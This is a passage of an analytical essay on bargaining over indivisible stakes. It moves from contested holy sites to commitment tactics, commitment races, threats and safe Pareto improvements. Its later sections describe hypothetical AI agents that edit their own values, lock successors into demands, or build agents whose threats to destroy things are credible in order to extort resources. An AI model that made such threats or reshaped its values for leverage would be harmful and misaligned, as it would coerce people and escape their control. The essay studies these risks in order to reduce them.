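According to Kono's summary, Hassner objects to theories of this type because, if leaders could easily create and dissolve indivisible issues, intractable disputes would be easier to end than they are, and nobody could tell in advance which disputes would become intractable. Goddard's view that leaders get trapped by their own arguments partly answers this objection. But her theory is still better at explaining a deadlock afterwards than at predicting one.

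### Shrines and lands

In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis distinguishes a sacred land, such as Israel, from the sacred spaces within it, such as synagogues and cemeteries. People build a sacred space, mark its edges and control who enters, and a wrong act can defile it. A sacred land has vague borders, and ordinary life there doesn't make it less holy. For example, a visitor in 1901 called Jerusalem "The Holy City" while describing the dung in its streets.

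Sosis concludes that people who revere a land have in mind both the physical territory and an ideal version of it. Jews say "Next year in Jerusalem" at the end of major festivals, but never "Next year in West Jerusalem", although few of them now go to the eastern part. The physical city is already divided in daily life, so negotiators could partition it if they left the indivisible ideal intact.

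Some of Sosis's evidence comes from interviews in the Israeli town of Tzfat, where people told him that the holy men buried there and in nearby Meron protected both towns from terrorist attacks. In August 2002, a suicide bomber killed nine bus passengers at the Meron junction. When Sosis went back to the same people, they said the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders.

The interviews show that believers can redraw a sacred border to protect a belief, but those interviewed gave up nothing by doing so. Surrendering territory is a harder test, and Sosis offers Gaza as an example. Israeli governments had proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, but Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005. This is weak evidence of what settlers would accept, because the government removed them against their will. Sosis also relies mainly on Israel, and says researchers need to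 check whether the argument holds for other lands.

The vague borders of a holy site can expand as well as shrink. Kono notes that some Jewish settlers and their American Christian supporters treat the entire territory as holy, and he suggests that a sacred space could in principle be global or even interstellar. He wants the public to demand that holy places have a "reasonable scope". Preservers who revered every untouched galaxy would fail that test, but they would be unlikely to accept it as fair.

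Borders may also become less flexible as a dispute continues. Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as territorial disputes age, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole, define its boundaries more clearly and find it harder to think of substitutes. If so, the flexibility Sosis describes would be most useful early in a dispute.

### The Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif

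Jews call the walled compound in Jerusalem's Old City the Temple Mount, and Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif, or Noble Sanctuary. It was the site of the Jewish Temple and now holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock. The compound ranks very high on both of Hassner's measures.

Israel captured the Temple Mount, known to Muslims as the Haram al-Sharif, from Jordan on 7 June 1967. Soldiers raised an Israeli flag over the Dome of the Rock, but the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, ordered them to take it down. Ten days later, he told the Muslim officials in charge that the Waqf, an Islamic religious trust tied to Jordan, would continue to run the compound, while Israel controlled security around it. Jews could visit but not pray there. They would pray at the Western Wall below, where Israel had just demolished a Muslim neighborhood to make room for them.

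Dayan's terms divided the uses of the place and left its ownership in dispute. They lasted partly because Israel's chief rabbis told Jews not to enter the compound at all. Jewish law forbids ritually impure people to enter the most sacred part of the Temple area, and nobody knows exactly where that was. Here, a strict religious rule reduced friction between the communities. Hassner (2025), in the updated edition of *War on Sacred Grounds*, still treats the 1967 arrangement as a successful compromise.

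Attempts to settle who owns the compound have failed. At the Camp David summit in July 2000, American mediators suggested giving the Palestinians custody of the compound while Israel kept underlying sovereignty. According to Breger (2021), Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, met the law professor Ruth Lapidoth that August to hear about alternatives to indivisible sovereignty. In December, President Clinton proposed Palestinian sovereignty over the compound and Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall. One version of his plan required both sides to agree before anyone dug under the compound or behind the wall.

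The rule about digging addressed a difference in what the two sides revered. Muslims worship on the surface, while any remains of the Temple would lie beneath it. If each side had cared only about its own layer, Hassner's boundary condition would not have applied. But each also worried about what the other might do above or below, so the layers were hard to separate. Both governments answered Clinton with reservations, and the talks ended in January 2001 without an agreement.

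Hassner puts much of the blame for the failure of Camp David on the mediators' insensitivity to religion. Kono cites an incident from Hassner's work in which Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, ended a discussion because Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, called the site the Temple Mount. The incident shows how much a name could matter, but not that greater sensitivity would have produced a deal, since the parties also disagreed about refugees, borders and security.

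On 28 September 2000, the Israeli opposition leader Ariel Sharon visited the compound with a large police escort. Riots there grew into the uprising known as the second intifada. *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard, 2009) gives estimates of 1,129 Israelis and 4,406 Palestinians killed in attacks over the following years.

The 1967 terms have weakened, partly because more rabbis now permit visits. The number of Jewish visitors rose from under 6,000 in 2009 to about 50,000 in 2022. In October 2015, Prime Minister Netanyahu restated the policy that Muslims pray at the site and others only visit. But in August 2025 Itamar Ben-Gvir, the minister responsible for the police, led Jewish prayers there, while Netanyahu's office said the policy had not changed. At the start of 2026, the ban on Jewish prayer was still official policy, but the police no longer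 enforced it consistently.

Many Muslims see Jewish prayer at the site as a step towards taking it over. Some might object less if they did not fear losing control. Moment's *The Trouble With Holiness* reports that senior Muslim clerics, some of them radical, could imagine Islamic solutions that allowed Jewish prayer there if the political issues were resolved. These private remarks are some evidence, though weak, that the obstacle is not purely theological.

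### Ayodhya

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born in the north Indian town of Ayodhya, on the spot where Muslims built the Babri Mosque in the sixteenth century. After clashes in the 1850s, British officials put up a fence. Muslims prayed inside it, and Hindus worshipped at a platform outside. In 1885, a Hindu priest asked a court to let him build a temple on the platform, which would have left the mosque standing. The court refused because it feared riots.

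In December 1949, Hindus secretly placed idols of Ram inside the mosque, and the authorities closed it to Muslim worshippers. The dispute became a national cause in the 1980s, when Hindu nationalists campaigned for a temple on the exact site of the mosque. On 6 December 1992, a crowd tore the mosque down. About 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

The claim grew from a platform beside the mosque to the whole site. The place was already holy in 1885, when the priest asked only for the platform. This fits Goddard's emphasis on politics and counts against the idea that a shrine's holiness alone determines what believers will demand. The growth of the claim also fits Hassner's view that disputes harden with age.

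On 30 September 2010, a High Court ordered the disputed 2.77 acres split three ways. It awarded one third to the infant Ram, since Indian law allows a deity to own property. Another third was for the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu monastic order, and the last was for the Sunni Waqf Board, which represented the Muslim claim. All three appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the order in 2011, remarking that nobody had asked for a partition.

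On 9 November 2019, five Supreme Court judges unanimously awarded the whole site to the deity and told the government to set up a trust to build a temple. They also ordered the authorities to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque. The judges held that the 1949 intrusion and the 1992 demolition were illegal, but they thought dividing the land would not bring lasting peace.

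The loser therefore received compensation in kind. Offering land for a new mosque is less insulting than offering cash, but it still treats the old site as replaceable. Muslim organisations disagreed about whether it was. The Waqf Board took the land, while the All India Muslim Personal Law Board argued that a mosque's site remains a mosque forever and cannot be exchanged. Prime Minister Narendra Modi led the consecration of the new temple in January 2024. Construction of the new mosque, about 25 kilometres away, had not begun by late 2025.

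The 2019 ruling did not lead to riots like those of 1992. But only about one in seven Indians is Muslim, and the governing party had long promised the temple, so the calm may reflect resignation more than agreement. Since the ruling, Hindu litigants have continued to press claims to mosques in Varanasi and Mathura, despite a 1991 law that protects the religious character other places of worship had in 1947.

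### Partition and rotation at Hebron

Jews and Muslims both revere a building in the West Bank city of Hebron as the tomb of Abraham and his family. Jews call it the Cave of the Patriarchs, and Muslims call it the Ibrahimi Mosque. For 700 years, Muslim rulers barred Jews from going past the seventh step outside the building. After Israel captured Hebron in 1967, both Jews and Muslims prayed inside. On 25 February 1994, Baruch Goldstein, an Israeli settler, shot dead 29 Muslims as they prayed there.

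Israel closed the building for several months and reopened it in two parts with separate entrances. Muslims received the hall of Isaac, and Jews the halls of Abraham and Jacob. Each community also has the entire building to itself on ten days a year, around its holy days. This rotation partly solves the problem of integrity, because each group can worship in an undivided shrine on the days that matter most to it.

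Kono quotes Hassner's view that forced divisions of sacred space tend to be unsatisfactory, unstable, routinely violent and short-lived. At Hebron, neither side regards the partition as just, and the city has seen much violence since. But the partition has lasted more than thirty years. Israeli soldiers guard it, and Israel can alter it without Palestinian consent. In 2021, for example, Israel began building a lift for disabled visitors despite objections from the Palestinian municipality.

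### Shared custody at the Holy Sepulchre

The Church of the Holy Sepulchre is a harder case for Hassner. Christians believe that it contains the places where Jesus died and rose again, so no Christian shrine is more central. Six churches share it. Ottoman decrees in 1757 and 1852 froze their rights to each chapel, lamp and hour of worship, and later rulers of Jerusalem have mostly kept this "Status Quo". Two Muslim families keep the key and open the door.

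The clergy share the building reluctantly. Repairing or even cleaning part of it can count as a claim to own that part, so the churches blocked urgent work for decades. In 2008, Greek and Armenian monks had a fistfight that went on until Israeli police stepped in. The churches agreed to restore the shrine around the tomb only in 2016, a year after police briefly closed it as unsafe.

Still, the six churches have divided a central and closely guarded shrine for more than 170 years with little loss of life. Hassner could reply that they belong to one religion, so a rival's prayers are less of a desecration than another faith's would be. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows his theory. The obstacle to sharing would then be how offensive each group finds the other's presence, more than a belief that the building must have a single owner.

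In *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, Dumper reviews a book by the political theorists Yuval Jobani and Nahshon Perez that sorts ways of managing such sites into five models. Its examples are the Status Quo at the Holy Sepulchre, closure at the Haram al-Sharif, division at Ayodhya, preference for one group at the Western Wall, and non-interference at Devils Tower in Wyoming. At the Western Wall, women have fought for the right to pray in their own way. Plains tribes hold Devils Tower sacred, and the US National Park Service asks climbers to stay off it voluntarily each June. Dumper finds the models thought-provoking but unconvincing, because the book pays too little attention to local politics.

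### Whether to involve the clergy

Hassner's main advice is to involve religious leaders. According to Naama, he argues that solutions failed whenever clerics had no part in the discussions. Along with Jerusalem in 1967, he cites as a success Mecca in 1979, when armed rebels seized the Grand Mosque. Islamic law forbids fighting there, but the senior Saudi clergy found legal grounds for the government to use force.

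A senior cleric responsible for holy sites in Jerusalem gave Dumper the opposite advice about the peace negotiations: "keep the clerics out of it". Kono also wants to keep religious claims out of the negotiations. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought citizens should justify coercive laws with reasons suited to public debate. Kono argues that people of every faith suffer from the violence, so the wider public should help decide how to end it.

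In both of Hassner's successes, the clergy's ruling suited the government that asked for it. Israel's chief rabbis wanted Jews to stay off the Temple Mount for their own reasons, and the Saudi clergy depended on the monarchy. These cases show that religious authorities can make a settlement easier to accept when they already favor it, but little can be inferred from them about disputes in which the clergy are the rivals, as at the Holy Sepulchre. A different weakness of Kono's proposal is that believers may regard a ban on religious arguments as another insult. The resulting agreement might then fail to satisfy the people most willing to fight over it, even if everyone else accepted it.

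### Northern Ireland

Leaders in Northern Ireland also described territory as indivisible, though it has no equivalent of the Temple Mount. Goddard traces the problem to the struggle over Irish self-rule, in which politicians competing for support justified their claims in ways the other side could not accept. Their principles were sometimes more flexible than they sounded. Unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, accepted a Northern Ireland with only six of the historic province of Ulster's nine counties, where they would have a secure majority. Irish nationalists claimed the whole island, and Ireland's 1937 constitution defined it as the national territory. Goddard puts the toll of the long conflict over Ulster at 3,624 dead and 40,000 injured.

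The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 left the border where it was. Northern Ireland remains in the United Kingdom unless a majority there votes to join a united Ireland. Unification would also need consent in the Republic. In the meantime, unionists and nationalists share power in a regional government, residents may be British, Irish or both, and joint institutions link north and south. In referendums that May, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic approved the agreement.

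Ireland also changed how it justified its claim. Its constitution used to define the whole island as national territory. It now recognizes the right of everyone born on the island to belong to the Irish nation, and allows unification only by consent. A nationalist can hold this new position without denying that unionists belong there too. Goddard's theory emphasizes this kind of change.

The wish to settle may have led to the new language, rather than the reverse. By the 1990s, many leaders on both sides had concluded that nobody could win by force, which gave them a reason to look for justifications that their opponents could accept. A referendum also suited the dispute, because voters can decide which state governs a region. Those who lose one referendum can hope to win a later one, unlike the loser of Powell's single coin toss.

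Comparing Northern Ireland with Jerusalem does not show whether Goddard or Sosis is right. Goddard would attribute the different outcomes to the arguments politicians used. Sosis could attribute them to what was in dispute, because Northern Ireland is a land in Sosis's sense, while the dispute over Jerusalem includes a shrine. A shrine that became shareable because its claimants changed their arguments would be better evidence for Goddard.

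### Who had the power to impose terms

Most of these arrangements depended on somebody strong enough to impose them.

| Arrangement | Who set the terms | What has kept them in place |
|---|---|---|
| Holy Sepulchre, 1852 | The Ottoman sultan | Each later government of Jerusalem |
| Temple Mount, 1967 | Israel, after winning a war | Israeli police, the rabbis' ban on entry and fear of wider violence |
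| Hebron, 1994 | Israel, after the massacre | Israeli soldiers |
| Ayodhya, 2019 | India's Supreme Court | The Indian state |
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | Two governments and most local parties | Referendum results, shared institutions and both governments |

The sultan was stronger than any of the churches, but he did not want the building for his own religion. Israel was itself one of the parties at the Temple Mount and Hebron. A party strong enough to impose a compromise on its rival can usually revise it later, and the growth of Jewish prayer on the Temple Mount shows that a compromise can be revised without any formal change. The arrangement the sultan imposed is the oldest in the table, but one case cannot prove that it lasted because he was neutral.

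Only the Northern Irish settlement won the consent of both communities in a vote, and even that one was backed by two governments. None of the shrines is a close model for settlers and preservers who have no stronger power above them. Settlers and preservers might copy the terms of these arrangements, such as rotation or separate uses, but they would need some other way to make the terms last.

### What famous conflicts leave out

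Hassner writes on *holy places*, a web page about his work, that conflict at holy places is inevitable and division impossible, except at small folk sites, and that coexistence is possible only "where it matters the least". His case studies can't support claims this broad. Researchers who want to explain violence naturally choose places that people have fought over, so Jerusalem and Ayodhya show how such conflicts develop but not how common they are.

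Suppose two religions both claim 1,000 shrines, and serious violence breaks out at 20 of them, all highly central. A researcher who studies only those 20 might conclude that people cannot share a central shrine. But if 400 of the peaceful shrines are just as central, the chance of violence at a central shrine is 20 in 420, or less than 5%. Centrality would still matter, because none of the less central shrines saw violence, but it would not make conflict inevitable.

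Some sites revered by more than one faith have been peaceful. Shia pilgrims visit the tomb of the biblical figure Ezra in Iraq, where caretakers have left the Hebrew inscriptions in place. Christians and Muslims both worshipped for generations at the monastery of Saint Elian in Syria, until the Islamic State destroyed it. But examples chosen for their harmony can also mislead. Almost all of Iraq's Jews had left by the 1950s, so no rival community is asking to control Ezra's tomb. The authorities removed some Jewish features from the tomb of Ezekiel, also in Iraq, during a later renovation.

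Researchers also tend to measure a shrine's importance after people have started fighting over it. Conflict can make a place more sacred, as Sheikh and colleagues' work on threat suggests, and it gives the authorities a reason to tighten the rules of entry. So high centrality and vulnerability may partly result from the violence they are supposed to predict. A fairer test would take shrines that were jointly claimed at some past date, rate them by their rank and rules at that time, and count how many later became sites of bloodshed.

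## Refusal to negotiate as a deliberate commitment

A party can gain by being unable to compromise, whatever it believes about the thing in dispute. Some parties therefore have a reason to claim that a stake is sacred or indivisible, or even to make themselves believe it.

### The advantage of being unable to yield

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained the tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, so he is not bluffing when he tells the seller he would rather lose the house than pay more than $16,000. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept it.

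The seller's one good reply is to find the third person, offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. The bet therefore works best if the third person is hard to reach, or if the buyer bets with many people.

Leaders can bind themselves by stirring up their own supporters. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that management could pay a wage of $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would get much less. Management may then believe that officials who accepted $1.60 would lose their positions. Governments do something similar when they arrange to be accused of appeasement for every small concession. The tactic requires an audience that can see both the original demand and the final deal. A party without such an audience can try to keep the talks secret, and if both parties fear deadlock,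 they may agree on secrecy. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he continually saw these ideas in practice during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters.

Calling a stake indivisible suits this tactic better than making a large numerical demand. Schelling doubts that anybody could firmly commit to a wage of $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would do almost as well. Preservers who demanded 69% of the galaxies would have the same trouble explaining why 68% was intolerable, whereas the principle that nobody may settle any galaxy leaves them no nearby position to fall back on. Leaders should therefore be most tempted to call a stake indivisible when their supporters can see and punish a concession, and the other side has no such audience but has enough room to give way. If the other side has too little room, the talks fail.

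Schelling also warns that observers can rarely tell whether someone used the tactic deliberately or by accident. Goddard's negotiators, who became trapped by their own claims, may not have planned it.

### Emotions as commitments

Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The economist Robert Frank built a theory around this kind of advantage in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins's (2012) review, Frank proposed that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt restrains people from cheating when they would benefit from it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

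*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a test of part of this theory. Online participants proposed how to divide a dollar with a partner, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The partner was really an actress, who sent a written demand and a short video in which she looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70%, participants offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, probably because participants already believed her.

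The experiment shows that anger can make an outrageous demand more credible, but not that angry people carry out their threats, because the actress was following a script. Bargaining over a dollar is also a poor model for bargaining over a homeland or a galaxy.

The theory behind the experiment is also disputed. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique of Frank, argues that his account depends on "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that it can be rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate and then stick to it. Critics have attacked that idea severely. One worry is that a rational person who can choose a disposition can also abandon it when keeping it would leave them worse off.

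Outrage over taboo tradeoffs may also work as a commitment. It is hard to win over a community with concessions if it turns against its leaders for merely considering an offer, as participants in the hospital experiment turned against the hesitant director. Nobody has shown that people hold things sacred because it strengthens their bargaining position. But if a feeling is harder to drop than a policy, preservers who are sincerely attached to the galaxies might get better terms than more calculating preservers.

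### When both sides can commit

Rivals can use the same tactic. In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford published a model in which two bargainers try to commit themselves without knowing how hard the other will find it to back down. A simplified version shows what can go wrong.

Two parties divide a prize worth 1. Each may try to commit to demanding 0.7, and a commitment holds with probability q. If only one commitment holds, that party gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both hold, the talks fail and each gets 0. If neither holds, they split the prize evenly.

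Against a rival who makes no attempt, trying to commit always helps, because it brings 0.7q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.2q. Against a rival who does try, the expected payoffs are:

Try to commit: 0.7q(1 − q) + 0.3q(1 − q) + 0.5(1 − q)² = 0.5 − 0.5q²

Do not try: 0.3q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.2q

Trying is better when 0.5q² is smaller than 0.2q, which means when q is below 0.4.

| Chance that a commitment holds (q) | Payoff to a party that alone tries | Payoff to each if both try | Payoff to a party whose rival alone tries |
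|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

When q is below 0.4, each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, and each gets less than the 0.5 it would have had if neither had tried. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarizes a similar result from Crawford's model. If a party is unlikely to lose much by backing down, disagreement is possible in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party would want to change alone). Weak commitments seem safe because they will probably fail, so both parties attempt them and occasionally both succeed.

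When q is above 0.4, each party wants to try to commit only if the other does not. If they must decide at the same time, then in the only symmetric equilibrium each tries with probability 0.4/q. Both commitments then hold 16% of the time, and each party's expected payoff is 0.42, however firm the commitments are. Real parties could do much worse if each felt sure that the other would give way.

As q approaches 1, the game becomes a race. The first party to commit gets almost 0.7, and a rival who hears of it in time will settle for about 0.3 instead of nothing. In Schelling's example, the parties bargain by letter and a signed demand is final, so each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. A party known to be unreachable has the advantage, because news of a rival's commitment cannot deter it. If settlers and preservers lived 100 light years apart, each could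 commit at any time in the century before the other's message arrived.

The threshold of 0.4 depends on the size of the demand and on what a breakdown costs. If the demand is z and each party gets d from a breakdown, trying to commit against a rival who also tries pays when

q < (z − 0.5) / (0.5 − d)

With d at 0, a demand of 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.8, because a party that yields gets only 0.1 and has little to lose by being stubborn too. A demand of 0.55 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so a modest commitment is much less likely to provoke a rival one. A milder conflict makes a rival commitment more likely. In the earlier example, the settlers and the preservers each expected 0.3 from a fight. A party with that expectation does better by answering a demand for 0.7 with the same demand than by yielding, whenever q is below 1.

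More elaborate models suggest that the ability to commit need not lead to disaster. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta lets each party's ability to commit depend on what both sides demand. Parties who know each other well agree immediately. When conceding carries an extremely large penalty, the model predicts the Kalai solution, in which the parties' gains are in a fixed proportion. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that the outcome approaches a generalized Nash solution as both parties' power to commit shrinks to nothing. These results assume that the parties understand the game and expect their rivals to understand it too.

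### Agents that could rewrite their values

People cannot simply decide to find a galaxy sacred, but an artificial agent might be able to edit its own goals, or hand its resources to a successor with different ones, and then prove to a rival that it had done so. In the game, q would then be close to 1.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. The post is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them bargain, each wants to commit first, so each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

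In this race, an agent can be the first to commit without being the earliest in time. If its rival works out what it has committed to, the rival must adapt, even if the agent has not yet acted. Learning about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage.

Even agents that only want to resist bullying could end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, one AI commits to punishing anyone who demands more than the Nash solution gives them, which is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other commits to punishing anyone who demands more than they get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. These solutions can differ considerably. Suppose both sides get 0 if bargaining breaks down, and the preservers' payoff falls only from 1 to 0.7 as the settlers' payoff rises from 0 to 1. The Nash solution gives the settlers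 1 and the preservers 0.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 0.77. Settlers who demand 1 would be following a respectable fairness rule, but preservers who follow the other rule would think the settlers were trying to take 0.23 too much.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. Ruinous fights are fairly rare in human societies, partly because people care about their reputations and can't simply decide to be resolute for life. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make itself that resolute by changing its code, and that reputation may matter less to an agent with few powerful rivals. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show how likely it is.

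In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent agent could escape a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within four days, its author had found a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Threats

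A party that refuses to yield leaves its rival with whatever happens if talks break down, while a party that makes a threat deliberately makes that outcome worse. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups could modify or bind themselves to produce things that others consider bad unless the others hand over resources. For example, the settlers could build an agent that enjoyed wrecking beautiful galaxies. Its threat to wreck them would be credible because it would enjoy doing so, and the preservers would have to give it resources to make it stop.

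Forethought argues that even a small risk that someone carries out a threat could remove much of the future's value. Suppose 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats. On a moral view that gives a unit of harm 100 times the weight of a unit of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. Even if nobody carries out a threat, groups unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources to groups that make them.

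Unbreakable contracts would help here only if there were limits on what parties could promise to do, because the technology that binds the loser of a coin toss to the result could also bind an extortionist to a threat. Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

Schelling's best defenses against extortion all have to be in place before the threat is made. The preservers could, for example, give control of their resources to trustees who have no authority to pay ransom. An extortionist who knew this would have nothing to gain from a threat. But if the extortionist has already made a binding threat, setting up the trust guarantees that the threat will be carried out, so the two sides can end up racing to commit first.

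### Sincere, feigned and adopted values

When preservers say that every galaxy is sacred, the settlers have three possibilities to consider.

| Kind of value | How the preservers came to claim it | What they do if the settlers will not give way |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | They would hold it even if it gained them nothing | Keep refusing |
| Feigned | They want a larger share and are pretending | Accept a smaller share |
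| Adopted | They changed what they value in order to get a larger share | Keep refusing |

The settlers could test whether the preservers are bluffing by making an offer that serves only the sacred value. They might propose to leave a group of galaxies untouched under neutral guardians, with no resources for the preservers. This should appeal to the preservers only if they really want the galaxies left alone. The test is imperfect, because sincere preservers might distrust the guardians, and a patient bluffer might accept one such offer to gain credibility. An agent could also open its code for inspection. Refusing would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a sincere agent might have other secrets to protect.

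Neither test exposes an adopted value, because the agent now wants exactly what it claims to want. The settlers could identify such a value only from the agent's history. They would need to know whether the value appeared before the agent had any idea that it would be useful in bargaining, and records of that could be missing or forged. The history of a movement can be even harder to classify. If its founders pretend, as a bargaining tactic, that galaxies are sacred and teach this to their children, the children may believe it sincerely without ever having chosen the tactic.

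In a single negotiation, the settlers have no material reason to treat sincere and adopted values differently, because refusing either leads to the same breakdown. But other groups learn from how the settlers respond. If the settlers give way to an adopted value, every other group has a reason to adopt one. Giving way to a value that a group would have held anyway encourages this less, though some groups may still adopt values and hope to pass as sincere.

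### Refusing to reward adopted values

The settlers could announce that they will not improve an offer to accommodate a value that a party adopted for leverage. Suppose commitments are certain to hold, so that an adopter gets 0.7 if the settlers yield and 0 if they refuse. If the settlers detect adoption with probability r, an adopter gets 0.7(1 − r) on average. This is less than the 0.5 it would get without adopting the value if r is above 2/7, or about 29%. A test could therefore deter adoption even if it missed most cases.

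The policy's main drawback is that it misjudges some sincere groups. Suppose the test detects 60% of adopters but misidentifies 20% of sincere groups as adopters, and the settlers deal with 100 groups in turn. Fifty are opportunists who would adopt a value if doing so benefited them, and 50 sincerely need 0.7. If the settlers always yield, they get 0.3 from each group, or 30 in total. Under the policy, the opportunists don't adopt the value and split evenly, which gives the settlers 25. Forty of the sincere groups get their 0.7, which leaves the settlers another 12, and talks with the other ten break down. The settlers' total is 37, more than they would get by always yielding. With only ten opportunists and 90 sincere groups, the policy would give them 26.6, which is less than the 30 from always yielding. In both cases, some sincere groups would suffer a ruinous breakdown because of their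 convictions.

The opportunists also have to learn of the policy before they change their values. Each time the settlers refuse, they give up the 0.3 they could have had by yielding, so they need a commitment to follow through. If the settlers and the preservers had different ideas of what counts as leverage, they could end up in the same kind of war as Kokotajlo's two AIs.

Schelling suggests the gentler response of helping opponents reinterpret their commitment. If the preservers have vowed to protect galaxies from destruction, the settlers might argue that a few research stations destroy nothing. Preservers who want to make a moderate concession could then do so without discrediting their principle. This should work best on people who were pretending and need an excuse, or whose vow was vague. An agent with a precisely written goal would leave much less room for argument.

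### Conditional commitments

Agents that can inspect each other's code could make commitments that depend on the other side's commitments. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of an agent that cooperates if and only if its counterpart has committed to the same rule. Two such agents could safely agree to an even split.

DiGiovanni also describes how this could fail. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. An escape clause could cancel either demand if the two proved incompatible. But an AI might reason that a rival that saw the clause would make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect.

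The 0.7 game shows why the clause does not remove the problem. Two parties with the clause get 0.5 each. If only one has it, that party gets 0.3 and the other gets 0.7. If neither has it, both get nothing. These are the payoffs of the original game with q equal to 1, so the parties face the same problem in deciding whether to include the clause as they did in deciding whether to commit.

### Safe Pareto improvements

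In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different approach, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties make the same demands as before but agree in advance to do less damage if those demands clash. They do not have to agree on what is fair.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could switch to a program that makes the same demand but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and both agents have switched, they struggle for control without the device. They could go further and agree to honor the result of a simulated war. The loser would still be tempted to fight a real one, as in Powell's coin toss,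 so the agreement would have to be binding.

Another method is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. The preservers could build an agent that objected to carving a certain pattern on a dead asteroid slightly more than to ruining a galaxy. An extortionist would get the same concessions by threatening to carve the pattern, so it would have no reason to threaten the galaxy. If it did carve the pattern, the preservers would lose nothing they had originally cared about. People who held the galaxy sacred might find it offensive to treat an asteroid as its equal, but an artificial agent need not.

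A surrogate goal is itself a value that an agent adopts for strategic reasons. If the settlers ignored all such values, an extortionist among them would go back to threatening the galaxy. A sensible policy would have to distinguish values that raise an agent's demands from values that only redirect threats against it.

Making conflict less harmful can also encourage it. Suppose q is 0.5 in the 0.7 game. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party tries to commit 80% of the time, both commitments hold in 16% of cases, and each party's expected payoff is 0.42. Agreeing on a fallback worth 0.2 to each party when both commitments hold would raise that payoff to 0.452 if their behavior stayed the same. But the fallback also raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.67, so both now try to commit every time. Most of the gain is lost because both commitments then hold in 25% of cases, which leaves each party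 with an expected payoff of only 0.425.

DiGiovanni discusses participation independence, a condition meant to prevent this. An agent satisfies it by making the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published the agenda, lists three obstacles to joining. The first is the temptation to make higher demands. The second is that willingness to join may affect how aggressive an agent seems. The third is that the parties may prefer different improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over.

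In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé identified conditions under which every agent would choose to join the same scheme. No agent would then do worse than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the 0.7 game, each party would get at least 0.3 instead of nothing, although they could have had 0.5 each by never committing.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents choose their commitments independently, and each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. They also expect that a counterpart who stays out of the scheme will not bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni says one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Unpublished work suggests the main argument may not require independent choices, but DiGiovanni still wants to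 check this.

Agents may also struggle to find a suitable improvement. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. They give methods that efficiently decide, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, but show that the problem is NP-hard in others, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

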